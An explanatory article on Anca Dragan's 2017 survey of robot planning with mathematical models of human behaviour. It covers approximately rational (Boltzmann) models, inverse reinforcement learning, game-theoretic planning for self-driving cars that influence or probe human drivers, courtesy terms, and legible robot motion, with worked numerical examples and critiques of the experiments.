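# Anca Dragan's "Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action"

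## What did Anca Dragan argue in her 2017 overview of robot planning around people?

In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017), Anca Dragan, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, surveys her group's research on robots that share space and tasks with people. She argues that these robots need a theory of mind in addition to a model of physics, because they have to predict what people will think, want and do. By theory of mind, she means a mathematical model of how people choose their actions and form their beliefs. She compares it to the physics model that a robot arm uses to predict what a cup will do when the arm lifts it, which an engineer may write as an equation or the robot may learn from data.

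Dragan's clearest example is driving. She writes that self-driving cars typically treat people as obstacles. The car predicts where each driver is heading and plans to stay out of the way. On a busy motorway, it can wait indefinitely to merge, because every gap looks too small if the driver behind it will hold speed whatever happens. Human drivers merge into such gaps all the time because they expect the driver behind to brake a little. A self-driving car can get stuck at a four-way stop for much the same reason. Better cameras would not help, because the mistake is in the car's prediction of what the other driver will do.

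Dragan offers no figure for how often cars fail like this. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, a poster she co-authored with Sadigh, Sastry and others, shows a milder version. A car that treats the other driver as a moving obstacle still changes lanes, but it plans conservatively and merges behind them. A car that models the driver's response merges ahead, anticipating that the driver will brake. Never merging is probably the extreme case, in dense traffic, of a caution that usually just delays the car.

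Dragan summarises thirteen studies by her and her collaborators, the oldest from 2013, and briefly discusses a couple of others. The paper contains no new experiment, and two of the studies she draws on were still under review when she wrote. She adds a common formalism, one set of equations that fits all the studies, and acknowledges that she supplied it "in retrospect". The formalism doesn't strengthen the evidence for any method, which still comes from the original study, but it makes it much easier to see what each study assumed about people.

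Dragan came to the subject from research on legible motion, which is robot movement that lets an onlooker quickly tell the robot's goal. This was the topic of her doctorate, which she completed at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute in 2015, according to a biography from CIPPRS, a Canadian society for computer vision research. She joined the Berkeley faculty the same year and set up the InterACT Lab, which works on algorithms for human-robot interaction. In *Anca Dragan*, a biography for L4DC, a conference on learning and control, she also describes herself as a co-principal investigator of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley centre that studies how to make machines pursue what people want. She later advised the self-driving company Waymo. By July 2025 she was working on Google DeepMind's Gemini model, according to the abstract of her conference talk *What to optimize for*,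 where she calls the choice of what to optimise a deeper and harder question than how to optimise it.

### Rewards, hidden parameters and beliefs

The robots Dragan discusses have a reward function, a rule that scores states and actions, and they look for the plan with the highest expected total score. For a car, the score might rise with progress towards the exit, drop sharply when another vehicle comes close, and drop slightly with each hard swerve.

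How much each of these counts depends on a set of numbers, or parameters, that Dragan writes as θ. Two drivers may care about the same things and differ only in θ. A driver in a hurry puts more weight on progress, while a cautious one puts more on distance. These parameters are hidden because nobody else on the road can see them. In a simpler task, θ may be just the person's goal, such as which of two bottles to reach for.

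Since the robot cannot look θ up, it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each value that θ might have. It revises the belief by Bayes' rule whenever the person does something. For that it needs to know how likely a person with a given θ would be to act in the way the robot has just observed. Dragan fills this gap with the approximately rational model, also called the Boltzmann model:

P(U_H | x⁰, U_R, θ_H) ∝ exp(R_H(x⁰, U_R, U_H; θ_H))

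Here U_H is the person's sequence of actions, U_R is the robot's, x⁰ is the starting state, and R_H is the total reward the person collects. In this model, people tend to choose actions that bring them high reward, and the more reward a mistake would lose them, the less often they make it.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a car starts to merge and the driver behind is equally likely to be patient or hurried. For a patient driver, braking has a reward of 2 and holding speed has a reward of 0, so the model gives a probability of braking of e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%. For a hurried driver, braking has a reward of 0 and holding speed has a reward of 1, so the probability of braking is about 27%. If the driver brakes, the robot's belief that the driver is patient rises from 50% to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%. The formula has no separate parameter for how rational the person is,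 so the scale of the rewards determines this. If every reward were multiplied by ten, the patient driver would brake almost every time.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies this inference to a person's whole behaviour to recover the reward function that best explains it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and finds behaviour. In the standard version, as Dragan describes it, a passive observer analyses recorded demonstrations that a person gave in isolation. She wants robots to draw the inference during the interaction, use their own movements to provoke informative reactions, and allow for people who behave differently because they know the robot is learning.

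The exponential formula has a weakness that Dragan does not raise in 2017. In *Robot Models of Human Behavior*, which she co-authored, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues trace the formula to econometrics, where it described choices among a few separate options. A robot arm or a car has a continuum of possible paths, many of them nearly identical. Suppose a planner lists ten slight variants of a route to the left of an obstacle and only one to the right, all equally good. The formula then gives a ten in eleven chance of going left, only because the planner listed more routes on that side. Bobu and colleagues instead propose a model in which similar paths affect the decision together.

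### The two-player game

Ordinary robot planning has one decision-maker. The robot acts, the world responds according to physics, and the reward depends on the outcome. Dragan adds a second decision-maker, and so the state x gets three parts, for the world, the robot and the human:

x = (x_W, x_R, x_H)

At each step the robot takes an action u_R and the human takes an action u_H. Each has a reward function:

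r_R(x, u_R, u_H; θ_R) for the robot

r_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ_H) for the human

Both reward functions depend on the robot's action and the person's action, which distinguishes a person from an obstacle. When a car cuts in, holding speed becomes a bad idea for the driver behind, so the driver's best action changes. An obstacle has no reward function, so it has no best action to change. The parameters after the semicolons may differ between the robot and the person, and neither necessarily knows the other's.

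Each side cares about its total over a time horizon T. For the robot this is

R_R(x⁰, U_R, U_H; θ_R) = Σ r_R(xᵗ, u_Rᵗ, u_Hᵗ; θ_R), summed from t = 0 to T,

and the human's total R_H has the same form, with r_H and θ_H. Game theorists call such a model a dynamic game: two agents act over time, and what each one gains depends on what both do.

Dragan chooses not to assume that the person solves this game rationally, in part because planning on that assumption is computationally intractable. The car's best plan depends on the driver's, which depends in turn on the car's, and both choose from a continuous range of speeds and steering angles.

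Even with unlimited computing power, the robot would still have to choose among solutions to the game. Each solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither side could do better by changing only its own plan. Dragan points out that there will be many equilibria when the two reward functions differ. Two cars that reach a crossing together have at least two, since either car could go first while the other waits. The robot cannot work out from the game alone which one the other driver has in mind.

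Dragan's remaining objection, which doesn't depend on the other two, is that people do not make everyday decisions by solving games. She cites a 2002 study by Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang of strategic reasoning in matrix games (small games whose payoffs fit in a table) and a book on bounded rationality by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Neither is about driving or handing someone a mug, but the claim is modest, and it is hard to picture drivers computing equilibria while they change lanes.

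It is less clear whether her replacements describe people any better. She says only that they "might better match what people do", and most of them still treat the person as quite rational. In the one she uses for driving, the person takes the robot's whole plan as given and finds the exact best response to it. This is simpler than solving a game but still demanding for an ordinary driver. In the abstract of a later seminar at Carnegie Mellon, *Optimizing for coordination with people*, she described human behaviour as "sometimes strategic, often irrational, and nearly always influenceable". The 2017 methods rely heavily on people being influenceable and make less room for their irrationality.

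### How the paper orders its approximations

Each method in the paper makes the game tractable by leaving out something difficult, and Dragan orders the methods by which difficulties she adds back. She begins with full information, where the robot knows the person's reward function and the person knows what the robot will do. In the simplest version, the two also want the same thing, r_H = r_R, and the robot plans for both of them as if it controlled the person's actions as well as its own. People depart from the joint plan almost at once, so the robot recomputes it at every step. She then considers a person who shares the robot's aim but looks only at the immediate reward, and after that a person with different aims, such as another driver. By this point the robot can influence the person's actions but not control them directly, which control engineers call an underactuated system.

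Dragan calls these first models "disappointing", because no robot will start with a perfect model of everyone it meets. In the second group of methods, the robot is therefore uncertain about the person and treats their actions as evidence. A car might edge towards a lane to find out whether the driver there is paying attention.

Dragan also argues that the problem extends well beyond driving, since a robot meant to help someone can't be sure of its own reward function either, because people are bad at writing down what they want. The robot should treat its designer's stated objective, and any later correction or order, as evidence of what the person wants. This argument connects the paper to research on value alignment, including two studies Dragan wrote with colleagues at Berkeley, on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and on the off-switch game.

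In the last group, the person is unsure about the robot. People watch a robot and draw conclusions about its goal, its driving style and even its confidence, and the robot can choose movements that make those conclusions correct. Dragan concedes that her research group currently gets this behaviour by adding communication to the robot's objective by hand. Ideally, the robot would communicate this way just by pursuing its ordinary reward, given a good enough model of how human beliefs lead to human actions.

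This order is logical rather than historical. The study of legible motion, in the last group, dates from 2013, three years before the studies of shared plans and merging cars that come first. The later steps also don't keep everything from the earlier ones. Once the person becomes unsure about the robot, the equations no longer include the robot's uncertainty about the person, and Dragan presents no method that handles both at once. Her general game does allow for both, and two strangers at a junction are normally unsure about each other. She calls her analysis "quasi-systematic", which seems fair.

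### The limits Dragan admits

Dragan writes that the work is limited "in many ways" and names two limits, both computational. A more complex model of the person makes it harder for the robot to produce its behaviour in real time. This is a problem for the driving method because the car must solve the driver's planning problem to evaluate each of its own plans. If the car is unsure what kind of driver it faces, it may have to solve that problem once for each kind.

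Later work from her laboratory addresses this computational burden. In *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues gave a robot several models of the person, some requiring more computation than others. The robot estimated as it went along when a better prediction would justify the extra computation. In a driving simulator, it could perform about as well as a robot that always used the best model, with far less computation.

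The other limit is poor local optima. A fast planner usually starts from one trajectory and improves it through small adjustments, stopping when none of them helps. For example, the first trajectory might have the car merge behind another vehicle. Merging ahead may be much better, but the trajectories in between hit the side of the other vehicle and score very badly, so the planner still has the car merge behind, even if its model of the other driver is accurate.

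## How can a robot plan when people react to what it does?

The first three planning methods in Dragan's overview all assume that the robot knows the person's reward function. They differ in how far ahead the person looks and in whether the person shares the robot's aims.

### A partner who follows the joint plan

In the simplest model, where the two share a reward function, the robot searches over its own actions and the person's actions together:

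(U_R*, U_H*) = argmax over U_R and U_H of R_R(x⁰, U_R, U_H)

"Argmax" means the choice that makes the total reward largest, and a star marks that choice. The robot has to keep recomputing this plan because people depart from their part of it. Dragan explains that they may care about something slightly different, not know what the robot is trying to do, or plan imperfectly.

Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured how much this replanning helps. They recruited 234 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed data from 196 after excluding those who failed attention checks or met a technical error. Each person moved a cartoon figure around a screen alongside a robot, in layouts with five or six tasks at different spots. Either partner could complete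 some tasks alone by reaching them, but others needed both partners at once, so whoever arrived first had to wait. The partners moved at the same speed, couldn't communicate, and shared the aim of finishing as quickly as possible.

Everyone played 45 rounds, covering 15 layouts with each of three robots. The fixed robot computed the best joint plan at the start and kept to its half unless the plan became unworkable. The reactive robot computed a new plan whenever the person reached a task. The predictive robot replanned earlier, while the person was still on the way. It received the person's true goal for half the participants and inferred the goal from the person's movement by Bayes' rule for the other half. The researchers made the human figure move along a curve so that its early movement could mislead the robot, whose inferred goal was wrong about 27% of the time.

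| Comparison | Time saved per round | Gain in rating (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive over fixed | 0.52 s | 0.72 |
| Predictive, inferring the goal, over reactive | 0.47 s | 0.91 |
| Predictive, told the goal, over reactive | 0.69 s | 1.44 |

A robot whose predictions were wrong more than a quarter of the time still saved about two thirds as much time as one with perfect knowledge. Participants also preferred working with the predictive robot, and this preference grew as they played.

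The savings in seconds are hard to generalize to other tasks because Liu and colleagues stopped the clock while participants chose their next task, and picked layouts on which they expected the reactive and predictive robots to perform differently. All three robots used the perfect-collaborator model, so the experiment gives good evidence for replanning but little evidence about whether the model predicts people well. Liu and colleagues call the model's central assumption unrealistic, but they think it did little harm because the robot corrected each wrong prediction quickly.

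### A partner who looks only one step ahead

Replanning deals with a person's mistake after it has happened. A robot that knows what mistakes people tend to make can try to prevent them. Dragan and colleagues, including Aaron Bestick, studied this in handovers. People often take an object in the way that is most comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to twist their arm or change their grip to put it down.

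In this model the person still shares the robot's reward function, but maximises it one step at a time:

u_Hᵗ*(u_Rᵗ) = argmax over u_Hᵗ of r_R(xᵗ, u_Rᵗ, u_Hᵗ)

The robot looks at the whole task. It works out how the person would respond to each of its possible plans, and picks the plan with the best total:

U_R* = argmax over U_R of R_R(x⁰, U_R, U_H*(U_R))

The person's actions are now a function of the robot's, which is what makes the system underactuated.

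In the handover study, the reward was the negative of ergonomic cost, the strain on the person's body. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot offers someone a mug that they want to put on a shelf. Taking it by the side causes 1 unit of strain at the handover and 6 at the shelf, while taking it by the handle causes 2 and then 1. The handle causes less strain in total, 3 units against 7, but a person who considers only the handover takes the side. If the robot turns the mug so that taking it by the side causes 4 units of strain at the handover, the person takes the handle and experiences less strain overall.

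The researchers tested the method in simulation and with real participants, and the robot led people to choose better grips. Unlike the equation above, their model assigned each grip a probability, and the robot minimised the expected cost. Dragan's overview gives no figure for how much strain people avoided.

The robot also needs to know what this particular person finds comfortable. In *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, Bestick, Pandya and colleagues had the robot estimate this during handovers by offering objects in different positions and observing how the person responded.

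Few people would object to a robot steering them towards a more comfortable grip, because the robot is rewarded for their comfort. The same mathematics becomes more contentious when the reward is for something else.

### A driver who responds to the car's plan

Another driver wants to reach their own destination, and the car wants to reach its passenger's. Sadigh and colleagues therefore gave the driver a separate reward function, R_H, and assumed that the driver takes the car's plan as fixed and finds the best response to it:

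U_H*(U_R) = argmax over U_H of R_H(x⁰, U_R, U_H)

Like the handover robot, the car then chooses the plan that maximises its own total reward given the predicted response. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a plan and a follower adapts to it.

Predicting a driver's reaction can change a car's plan, as an example with invented numbers shows. The car can merge in front of the driver or wait. Its reward for merging is 5 if the driver brakes and −100 if the driver does not, because the two crash. Its reward for waiting is 0. The driver's reward is −1 for braking and −100 for crashing. If the planner assumes the driver will hold speed, merging has a value of −100, so the car waits. If the planner instead predicts the driver's best response, it predicts braking, because −1 is better than −100. Merging then has a value of 5, so the car merges.

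Now suppose the driver may be distracted and fail to brake, with probability p. Merging is worth 5(1 − p) − 100p, which is positive only if p is below 5/105, or about 4.8%. With these rewards, the approximately rational model gives a probability of about e⁻⁹⁹ that the driver holds speed, which is unrealistically close to zero. A distracted driver isn't weighing the costs, so the car needs separate evidence about whether the driver is paying attention.

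#### Learning the reward and finding the plan

Real driving involves continuous steering and acceleration, so the car cannot list its options as in the example. It also needs a reward function for the driver. Sadigh and colleagues wrote this as a weighted sum of features, such as speed, position in the lane and closeness to other cars. They recorded one person driving in a simulator and used IRL to find the weights that made the recorded driving most probable. The planner then used those weights for every driver.

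To find a good plan, the car starts with one candidate and works out how a small change to it would alter the car's reward:

dR_R/dU_R = ∂R_R/∂U_R + (∂R_R/∂U_H)(∂U_H*/∂U_R)

The term before the plus sign is the direct effect, with the driver's actions held constant. The term after it is the effect through the driver. It multiplies the change in the driver's response by how much that change affects the car's reward. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle leaves out this second term.

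The remaining difficulty is to calculate how the driver's response changes. At the best response, no small adjustment improves the driver's reward, so the slope of R_H with respect to U_H is zero. If the car changes its plan slightly, the driver's response has to shift just enough to bring the slope back to zero. Differentiating that condition gives

∂U_H*/∂U_R = −(∂²R_H/∂U_H²)⁻¹ (∂²R_H/∂U_H∂U_R)

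The matrix in the first bracket describes how sharply the driver's reward falls away from its peak. A driver who would lose a lot of reward by deviating from the preferred manoeuvre changes it less. The car carries out only the first action of its plan, observes what happens and plans again.

#### What the cars did

Some of the resulting behaviour looks like communication. Sadigh and colleagues' car backed up slightly at a four-way stop to get a driver to go first, and it blocked two lanes to make a driver move into a third. The planner produced the reversing because it made crossing safer for the driver, and so made the driver more likely to go, not because anyone had programmed it as a signal. But the researchers did write the goal of letting the driver go first into the car's reward. Merging ahead didn't need an added goal, because it also emerged when the car just had to reach its destination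 quickly.

Ten licensed drivers, each with at least two years' experience, tried the system in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers gave the car three aims: to slow the driver down, to move the driver left or right, and to get the driver to cross a junction first. For each aim, they compared a car given extra reward for achieving it with one rewarded only for driving safely and fast. Drivers' behaviour shifted in the intended direction for all three aims (p ≤ 0.001), though not exactly as the planner predicted.

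Dragan describes the baseline in this study as a car that treats people as obstacles, but the study compared reward functions. It shows that a car with this model can influence drivers in a chosen direction, not that the model beats obstacle avoidance. The later journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), is a better source for that second claim. It reports that a car that accounts for the driver's responses when planning is more efficient than one that treats the driver as a moving obstacle.

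### Does the driver know the plan?

The best-response model assumes that the driver knows what the car is about to do and does not try to change it. Some of the same researchers, including Dragan and Sadigh, soon criticised both assumptions. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) point out that older planners made the car adapt completely to the driver, and that this model just makes the driver adapt completely to the car. They also consider it unrealistic for a driver to know the car's exact path more than a very short time ahead.

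One simulation demonstrated the problem with a robot car whose planner looked two seconds ahead. The robot car came up behind another car, whose driver held a steady 24 metres per second. At every step the planner predicted that the driver would accelerate hard to make room. The driver never did, and the robot car had to brake abruptly.

Fisac and colleagues propose planning at two levels. The upper level solves a game that covers five seconds in half-second steps, using a simplified model of how the vehicles move. At each step, the robot car and an approximately rational human driver choose again based on where the cars are, so the driver can react to what the robot car has done and affect what it does next. The solution gives every arrangement of the two cars a value, which is the reward the robot car can expect from there on. The lower level plans the next half second in detail and adds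 the value of the position it would reach to the plan's score.

In one test, the car began behind the driver in the neighbouring lane and had to merge ahead. It overtook but never merged when using the lower level alone, and completed the manoeuvre when using both levels. The researchers had left the 2016 method's influence term out of the lower level. When they restored it, the car tried to merge before it had passed the driver, and the two collided. In some other situations the term made no difference. These results count against the earlier method, but they come from only a few manoeuvres with simulated drivers.

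The car did not drive more gently when it planned with the more accurate game. In one overtaking test, it first drove up close behind the driver to pressure them into changing lanes. With a simpler version of the game, it overtook at almost 40 metres per second, about 5 metres per second above its target speed. Fisac and colleagues note that such behaviour depends on the reward function the designer chooses.

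The best-response model is also slow to compute, which is another reason to use it selectively. Sripathy and colleagues found that planning with it took roughly four times as long as planning for a driver who holds speed. An intermediate model, in which the driver plans sensibly but expects the car to hold speed, took about twice as long. In a tight merge, however, only the best-response model predicted that the driver would yield if the car began to enter the lane. Once the car had merged, the extra computation no longer helped.

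### Who pays for the merge?

In the invented merging example, the car gains 5 and the driver loses 1, but the car's reward function ignores the driver's loss. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), Sun, Zhan and colleagues, including Dragan, describe this as a growing problem. Selfish cars bothered no one when they always kept out of the way, but they start to cut people off as planners get better at predicting how people will yield.

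Their solution is to charge the car for the inconvenience it causes. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and the car minimises

C_self + λ · max{0, C_H − C_alt}

C_self is the car's own cost, C_H is the driver's cost under the car's plan, and C_alt is what the driver's cost would have been in some alternative situation. The number λ sets how much courtesy matters. In the merging example, the driver's inconvenience is 0 if undisturbed and 1 if the car merges. Merging is now worth 5 − λ to the car, so it merges only if λ is below 5. The maximum with zero means the car gets no bonus for leaving the driver better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues base this on the psychological finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

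Whether it is discourteous for a robot car to go first depends on the alternative we compare it with, and several alternatives are reasonable. Suppose a driver wants to turn right as the car approaches from the left. If the alternative is an empty road, or a car that exists only to help the driver, going first is discourteous, so the car slows down. If the alternative is the car keeping its speed, the driver would have had to wait anyway, so the car can go first without being discourteous.

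In simulation, a higher λ made the car leave larger gaps when merging and sometimes merge behind the driver instead. With a very high λ, one car reversed to block a third vehicle so that the driver could pass. The researchers concede that this may not be practical on a real road.

They also looked for courtesy in human driving, using 153 recorded lane changes on Interstate 80 in California. They fitted two cost functions to 100 of these, one with the courtesy term and one without, then used both to predict the other 53. The function with the courtesy term predicted paths closer to the real ones. The test on the 53 unseen cases matters because adding a term nearly always improves the fit to the original 100. The result suggests that drivers consider the person behind them to some extent, although a driver may also leave a large gap for fear of being hit. Both cost functions penalized being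 close to other cars, which makes that explanation less likely without ruling it out.

Courtesy leaves two problems unsolved. Someone still has to choose λ, and Sun and colleagues doubt that copying it from human drivers would produce the behaviour people want from a car. The car also still uses the best-response model to predict how much its plan will inconvenience the driver. If the driver hasn't noticed the car, that prediction can be badly wrong, however courteous the car is.

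### How real drivers react

Most of the later tests used simulated drivers, whose reactions came from the researchers' own models. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) started from recorded human reactions instead. Fifty licensed drivers in New York met self-driving cars at a four-way junction in a virtual-reality simulator. One type of car always yielded, another never did, and a third decided when to go using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers. The simulator matched the self-driving car's speed to the driver's so that they arrived at about the same time.

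The researchers then fitted response maps, formulas that predict how hard a driver will accelerate or brake. A map adds up the positions of both vehicles over a three-second period, using fitted weights and allowing half a second for the driver to react. It does not assume that the driver maximises anything, and it uses only what the car has already done, whereas the best-response model gives the driver the car's future plan.

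In 19 of the 31 combinations of junction layout, car type and crossing order with enough data, drivers reacted as expected, braking as the car crossed in front of them, waiting, and accelerating once the way was clear. Reactions also varied with the type of car. In one layout, when the car crossed first, drivers braked for the yielding and responsive types but accelerated if it was the type that never yielded, apparently because they expected it to be gone in time. In a layout where neither side had a clear right of way, drivers accelerated early towards the yielding car and held back from the other two.

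This supports Dragan's basic claim that a car's behaviour changes what drivers do. It is weaker evidence about the best-response model, because Broaddus and colleagues did not compare their maps with that model, and accelerating behind a car that will soon be gone could well be a best response. They report that every map had a mean squared error below 1, but this is an easy standard to meet. They measured acceleration on a scale from −1 to 1, so a formula that always predicted zero would have an error of at most 1. Most of the maps did much better than that, and the two poorest had errors of about 0.6.

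*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an earlier paper on the same experiment, found that drivers had more positive experiences with the responsive car than with the cars that followed a fixed rule, including the one that always yielded. Drivers seem to prefer a car that takes its turn, even though one that always yields spares them a delay.

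## How can a robot and a person work out each other's hidden goals?

When the robot does not know the person's reward function, Dragan has it infer the hidden parameters θ_H from what the person does. It takes the probability that the approximately rational model gives to the person's actions and multiplies it by its earlier belief b:

b′(θ_H) ∝ b(θ_H) · P(U_H | x⁰, U_R, θ_H)

If the robot updates its estimate of the person's goal only after seeing the whole movement, it is doing a Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning. A robot working next to someone usually can't wait that long, because once the person's hand has closed around a bottle, it is too late for the robot to get out of the way.

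### Inferring a goal from half a movement

The model gives probabilities for complete movements, but the robot has seen only the beginning of one. Dragan's solution is to add up the probabilities of all the complete movements that start in the observed way:

P(U_H^(0:t) | x⁰, U_R, θ_H) = ∫ P(U_H | x⁰, U_R, θ_H) dU_H^(t+1:T)

There are far too many possible endings to calculate this exactly. When θ_H is just the person's goal, the robot can use an approximation called Laplace's method, which needs only the best ending for each goal. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, use the resulting formula, written with costs instead of rewards. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal and cancels out, which leaves

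P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) · exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q))

Here S is the start, Q is where the hand is now, and V_G is the lowest cost of reaching goal G from a given point. The exponent is therefore the hand's progress towards G.

In an example with invented numbers, reaching either of two bottles from the start takes 10 units of effort. Halfway through the movement, the hand needs another 6 units to reach the right bottle and 7 to reach the left. It has made 4 units of progress towards the right bottle and 3 towards the left, so the odds favor the right by e⁴ to e³, or about 2.7 to 1. If both bottles were equally likely at the start, the robot now assigns the right one a probability of 73%.

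The predictive robot that outperformed the reactive one in Liu and colleagues' experiment inferred goals this way. Dragan also used goal inference to help an operator steer a robot arm remotely. Driving style is harder to infer than a goal because it consists of weights on many features, and each weight can take any value. Dragan and her colleagues therefore grouped drivers into a few styles, and their car keeps a probability for each.

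### Nudging a driver to see what happens

Watching a driver may teach the car nothing. On a clear road, someone who is paying attention and someone who is reading a text message may both just hold their speed. The car can learn more by doing something to which the two would react differently. Dragan gives it a reason to do so by adding a bonus for information to its reward:

U_R* = argmax over U_R of [R_R(x⁰, U_R, U_H*(U_R; θ̂_H)) + λ(H(b) − E[H(b′)])]

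θ̂_H is the car's current estimate of the driver's parameters. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is zero when the car is sure and one bit when two possibilities are equally likely. E[H(b′)] is the average uncertainty that will remain after the driver reacts, and λ sets how much reward the car will give up for information.

In an invented example, suppose a driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. If the car nudges towards the driver's lane, 90% of attentive drivers brake and 20% of distracted ones do. If the driver brakes, the chance they are distracted falls from 50% to 0.10/0.55, or about 18%. If they don't brake, it rises to about 89%. The car's uncertainty about the driver starts at 1 bit and falls on average to about 0.60, so the expected information gain from the nudge is about 0.40 bits.

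If the driver also braked at a second nudge, the chance that they are distracted would fall to 4.7%, assuming the two reactions are independent given the driver's type. That is just below the 4.8% limit in the earlier merging example, so the car could merge if attentive drivers always yield to a real merge. But the second nudge has a smaller expected information gain, about 0.26 bits compared with 0.40 for the first. If each nudge reduces the car's reward by 1 unit and λ is 3, only the first is worth making, because its weighted gain is 3 × 0.40 = 1.2, while the second's is 3 × 0.26 = 0.78.

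The car's behaviour thus depends on λ, which somebody has to choose. In principle, the car could do without λ by treating the driver's style as the hidden state in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one agent planning when it can't see part of the state. An agent that follows the solution to a POMDP gathers exactly as much information as will be useful later. Nobody can compute that solution for continuous steering and acceleration, so Dragan and her colleagues use the bonus instead.

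Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, tested the method in three driving scenarios. The car could nudge into a neighbouring lane, brake in front of the driver behind it, or inch into a junction. They compared this car with a passive one that updated its belief in the same way but had no information bonus. To model an attentive driver, they learned reward weights from recorded driving. They then manually lowered the weights on avoiding collisions to model a distracted driver. This adjustment produces roughly the right behaviour, although distraction doesn't actually make people care less about crashing.

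In simulation, the active car's belief was more accurate in every scenario, and the passive car sometimes classified drivers wrongly. This was an easy test because the simulated drivers behaved exactly as the car's model predicted.

Eight licensed drivers aged 21 to 26 then used a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each met both cars, sometimes while paying attention to the road and sometimes while playing a game on a phone. Averaged over both cars, the probability assigned to "attentive" was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The active car's belief was closer to the truth in both cases (p < 0.0001), though Sadigh and colleagues give no single figure for how much the nudging added. The p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the analysis tracked the belief over time for only eight people, and successive readings from one drive are far from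 independent.

The car also changed how it tested the driver as it learned. It returned to its own lane when the driver seemed distracted, and at the junction it stopped or backed up to make room. In the 2018 journal version, Sadigh and colleagues report that active information gathering improved efficiency as well as the estimates.

Neither the equation nor the experiment accounts for how a probe might change the driver. The method assumes that driving style stays fixed, but Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that a defensive driver might become aggressive when a car probes them. A nudge might also make a distracted driver look up. If they then braked at the second nudge, that would show that they are attentive now, but not that they were before or will be in ten seconds. The researchers did not test whether drivers would accept being probed, and many might not.

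### Movements that reveal a robot's goal

People have the same problem with robots, and Dragan models them with the same equations in reverse. The person expects the robot to be approximately rational and updates a belief b_H about the robot's hidden parameters:

b_H′(θ_R) ∝ b_H(θ_R) · P_H(U_R | x⁰, θ_R)

P_H is how likely the person thinks a robot with parameters θ_R is to move this way. The robot knows its true parameters, θ_R*, so it can look for the movement that maximizes b_H′(θ_R*).

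In the earlier example with two bottles, suppose a robot arm is reaching for the bottle on the right. If it takes the direct path, an onlooker is 73% sure of its goal by the halfway point. If it swings out to the right instead, at the halfway point it needs 7 more units to reach the right bottle and 10 to reach the left. It is only 3 units closer to the right bottle than when it started, compared with 4 on the direct path, but it is no closer to the left one, so the onlooker's confidence rises to 95%.

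Dragan and Srinivasa automated this exaggeration. Their program scores a movement by the probability an onlooker would give to the true goal, averaged over the movement with more weight on the early part. It starts from the most direct path and improves the score in small steps. With two goals, they found that the score kept rising as the path swung further out, well past the point where a real onlooker would have decided the robot was broken. They therefore limited how inefficient the path could be, to keep it within the range where their model of the onlooker was believable.

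To find the right cap, the researchers showed people slow videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals and asked them to stop the video once they were confident which goal it was heading for. They analysed 297 responses to the direct path and to paths with six caps from 10 to 320. Every path with a cap of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the direct one, and legibility peaked at 40. It did not fall significantly at higher caps, though the researchers had expected it to. However, people who saw the most exaggerated paths either guessed at once or waited until the end.

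A follow-up showed 90 people only the first half of the movement. Their confidence, which counted against them if they guessed wrong, was higher when the path was capped at 40 than at 320. Those who saw the 320 path were also more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither goal, an option the model of the onlooker does not include.

### Revealing a plan or a driving style

Sometimes the person knows the robot's goal but not how it will get there. Someone clearing a table with a robot wants to know which dishes it will take next. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, call a plan t-predictable if a person who has seen its first t actions can infer the rest. They measure this by the probability

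P(a_(t+1), …, a_T | S, G, a_1, …, a_t)

where S is the starting state, G is the known goal and each a is an action. In one of their layouts, a robot has to visit five targets. The shortest route begins at target 5, which leaves the order of targets 1, 2 and 3 unclear. If the robot begins at target 1 instead, the rest of the route is obviously 2, 3, 4, 5. The robot travels a little further so that its partner can plan around it.

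In an online experiment, 200 people saw zero, one or two of a robot's moves and predicted the rest. The model's predicted success rates correlated strongly with people's actual success (r = 0.87). This is good evidence that an approximately rational model can describe how people interpret robots, at least in a simple task. But the researchers chose layouts with the largest theoretical gains, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how much the method helps in general.

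Fourteen other people worked with a real robot. They steered a small toy robot to jam sensors at the last three of five targets before the larger robot arrived, so they had to guess its route. They succeeded more often when the larger robot planned to make its route clear after one move, and 12 of the 14 preferred this robot to the one that took the shortest route.

A robot that made its plan clear after two moves was less popular. Its opening moves could look senseless, and one participant who had seen fewer than two wrote, "I want to beat this robot against a wall." Even people who had seen both moves liked this robot no better than the one whose plan was clear after one.

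A passenger in a self-driving car may want to know whether it will cut in or hang back in traffic it has not met yet. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) chose example situations to teach people a car's reward function. Merging into an empty lane reveals almost nothing, but merging just in front of another car shows that the car puts efficiency ahead of keeping its distance from others.

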